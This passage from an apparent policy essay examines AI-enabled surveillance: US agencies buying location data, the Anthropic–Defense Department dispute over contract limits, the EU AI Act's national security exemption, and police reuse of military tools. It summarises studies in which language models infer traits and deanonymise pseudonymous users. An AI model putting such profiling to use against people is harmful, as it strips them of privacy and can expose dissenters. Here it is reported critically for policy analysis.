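But a hedge fund cannot arrest anyone. The justices in *Carpenter* were concerned with how much location records reveal, and the records reveal just as much when an agency pays for them. A 1986 law also forbids phone and internet companies, with some exceptions, to volunteer customer records to the government. But it lets them give the records to other businesses, which may then sell them to the government. If the aim of *Carpenter* was to stop the government from reconstructing someone's movements without a judge's approval, these purchases are a way around the ruling. The Supreme Court has not ruled on them.

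Data purchases, however, fit this view only loosely. An intelligence agency may buy data for a foreign purpose, but the same legal argument works for immigration officers or a county sheriff, who need no foreign purpose.

The intelligence agencies have written some limits for themselves. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection for "sensitive" purchased data, but it does not list location data as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court had required a warrant for it six years earlier. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of identifying information about Americans or reveals their pattern of life over an extended period, and chooses which safeguards to apply.

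### What language models add

Intelligence agencies combined these datasets long before language models existed, using software from companies such as Palantir. That software mostly linked records that shared a name, phone number or other identifier. A language model can also work from ordinary text that contains none of these, such as interview transcripts, posts or informants' reports.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking several models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the model worked roughly 240 times as fast as human investigators at about a hundredth of the cost.

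*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes using models to put names to pseudonyms by matching accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. At best, the methods found about two-thirds of the people sought, with nine in ten of the proposed matches correct. To check the matches, the researchers needed users who had publicly linked their own accounts, and such people may be less careful than someone who is trying to hide. Just Security also cites work in which models re-identified some participants in a set of interviews after the publisher had removed the identifying details.

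Other studies have found that models can infer people's political ideology from text that never mentions it. An analyst could therefore search a dataset for everyone who holds a particular view, for instance by asking who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise an anti-abortion rally. Older software could do something like this only after people had sorted the material into categories.

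CONUS Intel had about one agent for every 67 files. The Army needed a great many agents to keep files on 100,000 people, and any of them might talk. In 1970 a former Army intelligence officer exposed the programme. With a language model, a handful of analysts could cover far more people. There is no public evidence that an American agency has used a language model to search for people by their politics, but cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

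The answers may also be wrong. In one study, five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. Newer models may judge their own reliability better, but they probably identify people better too. Analysts also have a reason to accept doubtful results, since they may expect more blame for ignoring a true warning than for acting on a false one. The person concerned might then lose an immigration benefit or end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

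### Two limits in a contract

In early 2026 this became a public fight between the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

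According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the department used the model. The limits caused no trouble for some time. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

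That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, spent the winter exchanging drafts.

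On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply chain risk and cutting it off. Alternatively, the department might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

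Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Michael emailed Amodei the following morning to say they were "very close here" on a contract.

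### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

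Anthropic won in San Francisco on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Claude might contain back doors. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department had installed it. Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

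Four weeks later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the company's other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks could be manipulating a product to deny its function. Anthropic's inability to alter installed models did not help its case, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deception or an intent to subvert. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

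Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a buyer rejecting a seller who would not accept an essential term. The ultimatum supports the majority's view, since it concerned the contract and came before the ban. The ban on unrelated business is harder to explain on that view, because a buyer who only dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

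On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

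A win would come too late to keep the two limits in force on the department's classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

The department had already found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI maintains that its agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but any such prohibition depends on what the parties count as surveillance.

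### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the contract needed no ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because the law and the department's own policies already forbid it. The department also objected to a private company deciding what the military may do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made this argument to the appeals court. Joel Thayer, one of the institute's lawyers, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he argues that it may not build itself into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

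Michael also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the record before Lin contained no sign that anyone had tried to stop it.

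The democratic argument is serious. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally. The argument that the law already forbids mass surveillance is weaker. Just Security points out that the government does not count purchases of commercial data, or foreign programmes that sweep up Americans' messages, as mass domestic surveillance. The assurance therefore does not cover most of what worries the critics.

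Anthropic's case starts from the same weakness in the law. Amodei argued that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these harmless-looking pieces of data into a picture of anyone's life. The company also told the department that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, described in a brief to the appeals court how much data the department and other agencies gather and the dangers of applying AI to it.

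A contract is still not a good substitute for a statute. Anthropic could not check whether the department was keeping to the contract's terms, and those terms protected nobody once the department had switched suppliers. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, so he was evidently claiming only a right not to supply AI for this use, not a right to stop the government from using it this way.

Anthropic's limit and the Pentagon's assurance both protected only Americans. The company's terms still allowed the department to use Claude to analyse the foreign intelligence it had collected, and they did not ban profiling the population of another country.

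Defenders of this arrangement can reply that every state spies abroad, and that an American agency has less power over a teacher in Lyon than the French police do. That is usually true, but the agency could still pass what it learns to the French government or have her turned away at the American border. In a war zone, surveillance can lead to killing. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacted whom and when.

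Leaving foreigners out also weakens the protection for Americans. An agency that runs a model over foreigners' messages will also run it over Americans' replies, and it can describe all of this as foreign intelligence.

### Two presidential memoranda

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework that listed prohibited uses of AI in defence and intelligence. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to take humans out of the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it.

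The list was narrower than it first appears. The word "solely" let an agency track a protester if it also had another reason. The rule on political identity covered faces and voices, but not what people write. An agency could have had a language model read posts for signs of dissent without breaking that rule, though it might have broken the one on profiling.

Other risky uses required safeguards, but an agency's own AI chief could waive those safeguards. Just Security calls the memorandum and framework an important step, but says they left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

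Trump rescinded both in June 2026 and replaced them with NSPM-11, which also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military To Accelerate Use of AI While Protecting Americans* quotes the memorandum's restriction on using AI to "conduct unlawful surveillance against the American people", to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias. The memorandum also requires agencies to respect civil liberties, the Constitution and the privacy laws that protect American citizens.

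The ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little, since agencies already had to obey the law. If an agency may lawfully buy a city's location records, NSPM-11 does not stop it from using a language model to analyze them. The 2024 rules prohibited at least a few things that might otherwise have been legal, but one signature was enough to remove those rules, so they were not a secure protection either.

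The government was due to issue a separate policy on AI governance and safeguards in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. Until it does, agencies have little public guidance on what they must do to keep NSPM-11's general promises.

### The bills to ban purchases

Congress could bind every federal agency, whatever software it uses and whoever is president, which neither a contract nor a memorandum can do. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, with Republicans and Democrats on both sides, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would have barred federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

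The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could keep buying the data while American agencies could not. That is correct, but it is a better argument for stopping brokers from selling the data to anyone than for letting the government keep buying it.

The bill would close the loophole for new purchases, but it would do much less about data that agencies already hold, and nothing about messages they collect under Executive Order 12333 or Section 702. A ban on buying records might also tempt companies to sell conclusions drawn from them, such as a list of people likely to attend a protest, so the bill would have to cover these too. The version the House passed protected only people in the United States and Americans elsewhere, so agencies could still have bought the location history of almost anyone else.

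The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a broader proposal with sponsors in both parties, was still pending in the summer of 2026. Its 2023 version combined limits on data purchases with a warrant rule for searching Section 702 data for Americans. This is more sensible than a purchase ban alone, because an agency that loses only one source can turn to the other. But it also creates more opponents, since anyone who objects to either half has a reason to vote against the bill.

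Some states have acted before Congress. In 2025 Montana became the first to restrict its agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant to demand. But a state cannot impose that rule on the FBI or the Pentagon. Any federal bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

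## The view that rules should follow the use: Europe's AI law

Neither Anthropic's contract nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could stop a city police force from using the same software. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, a system's purpose mostly determines which rules apply. Detectives who use a face-matching program to look for a robber have to follow the rules for detectives, even if an army paid for the program or first used it in a war.

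Rules that follow the use are an attractive answer to inward transfer, because legislators don't have to guess which military tools will be used at home. But such rules also give governments a reason to choose carefully how they describe a tool's purpose.

### Purpose, not origin

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems that people sell, install or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because of the word "exclusively", a product that a company sells to both armies and police comes under the Act, although the army's own use of it stays outside.

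Under *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a military system that someone uses "temporarily or permanently" for law enforcement falls within the Act, and whoever uses it that way should make it comply. A police force that borrows an army's software for a weekend is therefore covered. Conversely, a police system falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security.

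A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself. Its lack of binding force probably matters little here, because the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) leads to the same result.

According to the recital, the Act leaves out war because international law is the better framework for lethal force and other military activities, and national security because the EU's treaties leave it to each member state. The first reason fits the change-of-use rule well, because the Act starts to apply roughly where the law of armed conflict stops. But when a government invokes national security at home, no comparable international rules on AI apply, only national law and general human rights law.

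The meaning of "military" is also unclear. ECNL (2022), a European centre that works on civil society law, asked whether the exclusion in an early draft would cover peacekeeping, post-conflict stabilisation, and help for other countries fighting terrorism on their own territory. A European peacekeeper who checks faces at the entrance to a market, for example, is doing much the same job as a police officer. The final article does not settle the question.

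### What police may not do

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The table shows the bans that matter most to police and, for comparison, the rule on searching recorded images.

| Police use | Rule | Exceptions | Who must authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public places | Banned | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | A court or independent authority, in advance; in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours |
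| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | Helping a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if verifiable facts already link that person to it | Nobody |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Banned | None | Not applicable |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from faces or bodies | Banned | Labelling lawfully acquired images, and sorting biometric data for law enforcement | Nobody |
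| Searching recorded images for a face | Allowed, with duties from December 2027 | Untargeted searches stay forbidden | A court or administrative authority, within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect |

The ban on live recognition is the strictest and most detailed. "Live" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute before running the search. The list of serious crimes has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder, rape and armed robbery, and the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police may not use live recognition to identify a shoplifter, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes.

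Even for a murder suspect, police may use real-time biometric identification only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, within set limits of time and place. They must first assess the effect on people's rights and register the system, though registration can wait in an emergency. They must notify two regulators of each use, and they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. If the court refuses an emergency request, they must stop at once and delete everything.

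A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and it may set stricter rules. Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU rules on policing, may decide not to apply the ban.

The ban on crime prediction is weaker because it covers only predictions based "solely" on a person's profile or traits. Police may not rate a man as a likely burglar from his age, address and debts alone. If they already have evidence that ties him to a burglary, they may use software to help assess his involvement. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how much evidence is enough, and no judge has to check that beforehand. Forecasting which streets will have burglaries is generally outside the ban because it does not rate individuals, though it can still lead police to send more officers to the same neighbourhoods.

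Companies that breach a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much its regulators can fine public bodies, so a police force that breaches a ban might pay nothing.

### The postponed duties

Most AI that police use is legal but "high-risk", so its makers and users have extra duties. The category includes AI that searches for faces, assesses the reliability of evidence or estimates whether someone will reoffend. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, the EU delayed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators.

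The high-risk requirements, unlike the bans, have a grace period for systems already in use. If a company lawfully sells or installs the first unit of a model before December 2027, it can keep supplying identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A police force that buys an existing model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply.

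### A battlefield system joins the city police

Suppose a European army uses software at checkpoints to compare faces with a list of enemy fighters. The Act does not apply to this use. In 2028 the army gives a copy of the software to a city police force, which wants to search recorded video for suspects and sometimes run live searches.

Somebody must now take on the duties of a "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed and then supplies it or puts it into service. That will be the manufacturer if it sells the police their own version, but probably the police force if the army hands over a copy. Article 25 makes anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one its provider, but only if the system was already on the market or in service, and it is debatable whether military service counts. The recital avoids that difficulty by making the entity that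 uses the system for policing responsible for compliance.

The provider must:

- assess the risks and test the system's accuracy for its new purpose
- use data that adequately represent the people the police will search for
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- design it so that people can oversee it and override it
- put it through a formal assessment and register it

The second duty may be the hardest to meet, because a program that an army tuned on men of fighting age may work poorly on elderly women. The Act requires someone to measure this before police rely on the system.

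The police have duties of their own as users. They must assess the effect on people's rights before first use and send the results to a regulator. Trained staff with the authority to intervene must oversee the system. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national law treats this double check as disproportionate. The police must also keep the logs for at least six months, suspend the system if it appears dangerous, record every face search in the police file and report on their searches each year.

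The army's list of fighters would be almost useless under these rules, because a police search needs a link to a particular offence, threat or missing person. For live searches, the police would also need a national law allowing them, a court's permission and a named target.

The timing of the handover could delay much of this. If it took place in early 2027, only the bans would apply at first. The manufacturer might then argue that the army's copy counts as an earlier unit of the same model, which would postpone the other duties until 2030. That argument looks weak because the Act does not cover military systems, but the amended text does not address it.

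### The same cameras under another label

Now suppose the interior ministry tells the same officers to use the same software to look for foreign agents at a march. It calls this a national security operation.

Every duty in the previous example no longer applies. Under the Act, the police don't need a court's permission, a specific target or a listed offence. They don't have to assess the effect on people's rights, keep the logs or tell a regulator, and no provider has to test the system. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers the police and could also cover a private contractor. The EU's main law on police data also excludes national security.

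The Act does not require the ministry to announce or justify its choice. A regulator could in principle object that the operation was really policing, but only if it learned of the operation.

The national security label has some limits. If the police used the matches to prosecute marchers for blocking a road, the purpose would no longer be exclusively national security, and the Act should apply to that use. But the Act treats preventing a terrorist attack as a police purpose that can justify live face recognition, while the EU's highest court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. A government that fears an attack can therefore plausibly choose either set of rules. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says the difficulty of telling national security from public security creates legal uncertainty but might also limit the exemption.

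Police helped shape some of the Act's other exceptions. *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors European policing, describes lobbying by an informal body of senior officers. According to an internal document that Statewatch obtained, the lobbying "triggered important changes" in EU governments' position, including on face recognition and exceptions for law enforcement. Statewatch also objects that the Act exempts the EU's large migration and police databases until 2030, permits widespread secrecy, and lets companies decide that their own products are not high-risk.

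The last complaint is fair, but a company can use that exemption only if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The company must also document its reasons for claiming the exemption, which a regulator can ask to see.

### Face recognition at Budapest Pride

A government may not need to invoke national security. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police ban events that broke a law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The measure was aimed at Budapest's annual Pride march, and people who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Parliament also extended police use of face recognition to all petty offences so that officers could identify the marchers. The government said the purpose was to protect children.

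Whether this broke the AI Act depended largely on timing. Under the Hungarian system, police send an image to a state forensic institute, which compares it with official photographs. If the institute returned a name during the march, critics could argue that this was live recognition. Live recognition would be illegal in this case because attending a banned march is not on the list of serious crimes and does not carry four years in prison.

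If police photographed the crowd and ran the search the following week, the ban on live recognition would not apply. The search would fall under the rules on recorded images, which do not start until December 2027. Those rules will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a criminal offence, and a petty offence that carries only a fine may not count as one. But they will also waive authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from verifiable facts, which sounds very much like putting a name to an unknown marcher in a photograph.

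The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with well over 100,000 people. Police later said they would not fine participants, so the episode did not lead to a ruling on the Act. It suggests that the gap between two starting dates can matter as much as an exemption.

Human rights law already covered such cases. Moscow police used face recognition to trace the protester Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of another activist, and they apparently used live cameras to find him. His offence was failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration, and he had endangered nobody. The European Court of Human Rights held that using such intrusive technology against him was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. Hungary, unlike Russia, must still follow that court's rulings.

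### What courts can still review

Defenders of the Act can answer that citing national security has never been enough to stop European judges from reviewing a law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered French and Belgian laws that made telecom companies store records of everyone's calls and movements. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. The court disagreed, ruling that a state may decide how to protect its security but does not escape EU law merely by giving security as its reason.

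The judges then ruled that a government could order general storage only for a limited time and in response to a serious threat that was real and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body had to be able to review the order. They set similar conditions for automated analysis of the records. The criteria used in the analysis had to be specific, reliable and free of discrimination, and a person had to re-examine each positive result before the state acted against anyone. Many of these conditions resemble what the AI Act requires of police.

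On the same day, the court rejected a British scheme under which telecom companies passed records in bulk to the intelligence agencies.

These rulings depended on the duties that governments had placed on private companies. The court accepted that if a state intercepts communications itself, without using the companies, its own law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead. A police force that runs its own software on its own cameras seems closer to this situation. The rulings are more relevant where a government relies on a private supplier. There the AI Act seems to conflict with them, because it exempts national security work regardless of who does it. Verfassungsblog suggests that a future judgment could bring the Act's scope back into line with the earlier cases.

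The European Commission also leans towards a narrow reading of the exemption, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The human rights court in Strasbourg has no national security exemption of this kind, so it can also review a state's own surveillance. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), it examined the powers of an anti-terrorism unit in the Hungarian police. For national security purposes, the unit could secretly search homes and record communications with a minister's permission and without a judge's approval. The court found that the law violated the right to privacy because it could be applied to almost anyone and lacked adequate safeguards. In 2022 it found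 another violation under the same rules.

So the reply is right in law, because the label removes the AI Act's duties but not all judicial review. In practice, judicial review is a poor substitute for those duties. The Act makes police ask permission before a live search, whereas a human rights case usually comes years later, and only if someone suspects the surveillance.

### Selling abroad what Europe bans

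The Act bans certain systems from the EU market and from use in the EU. "Placing on the market" refers to the Union market, so a company in Lyon may develop a program that predicts crime from people's personalities and sell it to a police force on another continent, as long as the program's results are not used in the EU. The ban on live face recognition covers only its use, as the Commission's guidelines confirm, so a company can sell such a system even to police inside the EU.

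This trade existed before the Act. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho had won a contract in 2015 to supply Shanghai's police with face recognition. A separate EU regulation now lets governments block exports of some surveillance technology that may be used for repression, but it works case by case and doesn't adopt the AI Act's list of bans. The Act bases those bans on human dignity and fundamental rights, which aren't peculiar to Europeans. Those reasons hardly fit the practical argument for leaving the list out of the export regulation, which is that police abroad could buy the same software elsewhere.

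### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-country body that includes the Strasbourg court, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed on the first day.

The convention's exemptions resemble those of the AI Act. National defence is entirely outside the convention. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The AI Act's exemption has no such wording. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary policing, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. It also covers dual-use systems when their intended purpose is unrelated to national security, which is roughly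 the Act's rule on change of use.

The convention restricts the police far less, though. It lists no banned uses and only requires each country to consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. It does not require a court's permission for face recognition. States that join report to a conference of the other members, but someone the police wrongly identify cannot file a complaint there.

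## Surveillance and targeting tools that moved from war to home

The EU's rule on change of use assumes that police will sometimes get hold of military systems. Critics of American foreign policy make the stronger claim that a government eventually does to its own people what it does to foreigners. Some add that differences in law explain this, because a government tries out abroad what it may not do at home, gets used to it and brings it back. Tools might also come home for reasons unrelated to law, for instance because the police would have bought them anyway.

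### The boomerang

Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique, described a "boomerang effect" in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950). He argued that colonial rule brutalised the colonisers, and that the Nazis applied to Europeans methods that Europe had kept for Algerians, Indians and Africans. He said little about how any particular method moved from the colonies to Europe.

The historian Alfred McCoy traced one route in *Policing America's Empire* (2009). After the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, an army officer named Ralph Van Deman helped build files on leading Filipinos, covering their appearance, finances, relatives and political ties. He came home in 1902 and found the army had little interest in his skills. In 1917, when the country entered the First World War, he finally persuaded the secretary of war to set up a military intelligence division, which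 he then ran. Its civilian partner, the American Protective League, carried out more than three million "investigations" in little over a year.

Van Deman brought the method home, but the First World War created the demand for it. Some of what he built did not last. The government stopped using private citizens as spies after the partnership became public in 1919, and in 1929 the secretary of state closed the code-breaking office that had grown out of the division.

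In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Coyne and Hall turn such stories into a general theory. They argue that intervening abroad lets governments experiment with controlling people, free of most of the limits that apply at home. The methods then come home in three ways. People who learned their skills abroad take jobs at home, organisations change as those people gain influence in them, and equipment built for war proves useful to the police. Coyne and Hall don't claim that this always happens. Voters would notice and reject some methods, such as the mutilations that King Leopold of Belgium's agents carried out in the Congo, but discreet methods like surveillance are easier to bring home.

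The theory is hard to refute because it allows for several routes and delays of decades, so almost any police tool with a military past can count as confirmation. A fairer test is to follow particular tools, including some that failed, and ask which legal authority the police relied on.

Looser rules abroad might let an army develop a surveillance or targeting tool by using it on people who cannot sue. But those rules help bring the tool into domestic use only if the government relies on its wartime or foreign powers to acquire it or use it at home.

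### Cameras over Baltimore

In the mid-2000s, roadside bombs were killing American soldiers and Iraqi civilians. An Air Force team under Lieutenant Colonel Ross McNutt built Angel Fire, a set of aircraft cameras that photographed a whole city about once a second. After an explosion, analysts could run the pictures backwards to see who planted the bomb and where they came from. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset*, one colonel compared it to Google Earth combined with TiVo, a recorder that lets viewers rewind live television. The system reached Iraq in 2007.

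McNutt retired that year and started a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to sell the idea to American cities. Its *History* presents the police work as a continuation of his military career, a very clear example of Coyne and Hall's first channel. The company flew short operations in Philadelphia, Charlotte, Compton and Dayton. Baltimore's police used its planes secretly in 2016 and stopped when reporters found out. In 2020 they tried again openly, with $3.7 million from Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy.

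The police relied on Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s about marijuana growers, not on any wartime power. Those decisions let officers look down without a warrant at anything visible from public airspace. The police also argued that the system could not follow people in real time and showed each person as a single dot.

The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes how analysts could use the dots to identify people. Each image covered about 32 square miles, and the planes aimed to watch 90% of the city for twelve hours a day. Between 15 and 25 analysts traced people and cars to and from crime scenes, then looked for when a target passed a street camera or number plate reader, which could reveal who it was. The contract also allowed real-time tracking in emergencies. The company was supposed to delete images after 45 days, but auditors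 found that it was keeping most of them indefinitely.

RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) found that the planes provided evidence in only 10% of the murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings they were meant to help solve. They flew only by day, and the company never used its planned third aircraft. Among cases that police had not solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. RAND estimated that the programme might have helped solve 11 extra crimes. On the planned budget, that comes to about $335,000 each, which is expensive but perhaps not excessive for a murder. The estimate was preliminary, and Arnold Ventures paid for both the planes and the research.

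The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020) describes a survey of almost 850 people that found some local support for the plane programme.

The flights ended in October 2020, and a new mayor who opposed them took office in December. The city cancelled the contract the following February. The appeals court ruled four months later, in June 2021, deciding eight to seven that police needed a warrant because they could piece together a person's life from all his movements. So local politics stopped the programme, and the ruling made it hard to restart in Maryland or to copy in the four other states under the court's authority.

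### Face recognition, from checkpoints to the street

American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan fingerprinted, photographed and scanned the eyes of people they stopped. When they left Iraq in 2011, the military held records on about three million Iraqis. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2009) points out that the Defense Department had borrowed these practices from big-city police. Police fingerprinting in turn owed much to colonial rule. Edward Henry, the British head of the Bengal police, introduced a system for classifying prints in the 1890s, and Scotland Yard adopted it in 1901. Whether biometrics count as a military tool adopted by police or the reverse therefore depends on the starting date.

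Williams's 2015 article *Facial Recognition Software A New Tool For Local Police* reported that dozens of American police departments were adopting face recognition, which the military and intelligence agencies had used for years in Iraq and Afghanistan. In San Diego, a leading example, the project's budget was more than $800,000 in 2014, and federal grants paid for much of it, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Use of Facial Recognition Software By San Diego Law Enforcement Increasing*. The number of authorised users rose more than thirteenfold in two years. Williams reported that guidelines were few and complaints frequent, but the city's police called the allegations of privacy violations false, according to Identity Week's *San Diego PD slam NYT report on facial recognition technology use*.

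The best-known system today, Mobile Fortify, derives most directly from airport face checks rather than from war. It is a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to scan people's faces. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app and shared it with ICE. NEC, a Japanese electronics company, supplies the matching software. The app sends an agent's photograph to the service that CBP uses to check travellers' faces. If the face produces no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those.

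The app's legal basis is immigration law, which lets officers question people they believe to be foreigners about their right to be in the country. Courts have generally not treated a photograph taken in public as a search. Travellers have to identify themselves at an airport even if no one suspects them of anything, and the app uses pictures taken under that rule to identify people on the street. This legal gap lies between the border and the interior rather than between war and policing. Military records play a smaller part. The Pentagon shares biometric data with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), mainly so that border officers can recognise people whom soldiers recorded abroad.

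The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a face-scanning app that draws on more than 1.2 billion face images (Bloomberg, *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database*, 2026). Agents had reportedly used it 100,000 times by February 2026 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*). The department scans citizens as well as foreigners, and people cannot refuse a scan. It keeps the photographs for 15 years, even when they match nobody. Agents used the app throughout a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 that led to 4,000 arrests, according to an estimate by the city of Minneapolis. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app as turning immigration enforcement into a dragnet that reaches citizens too.

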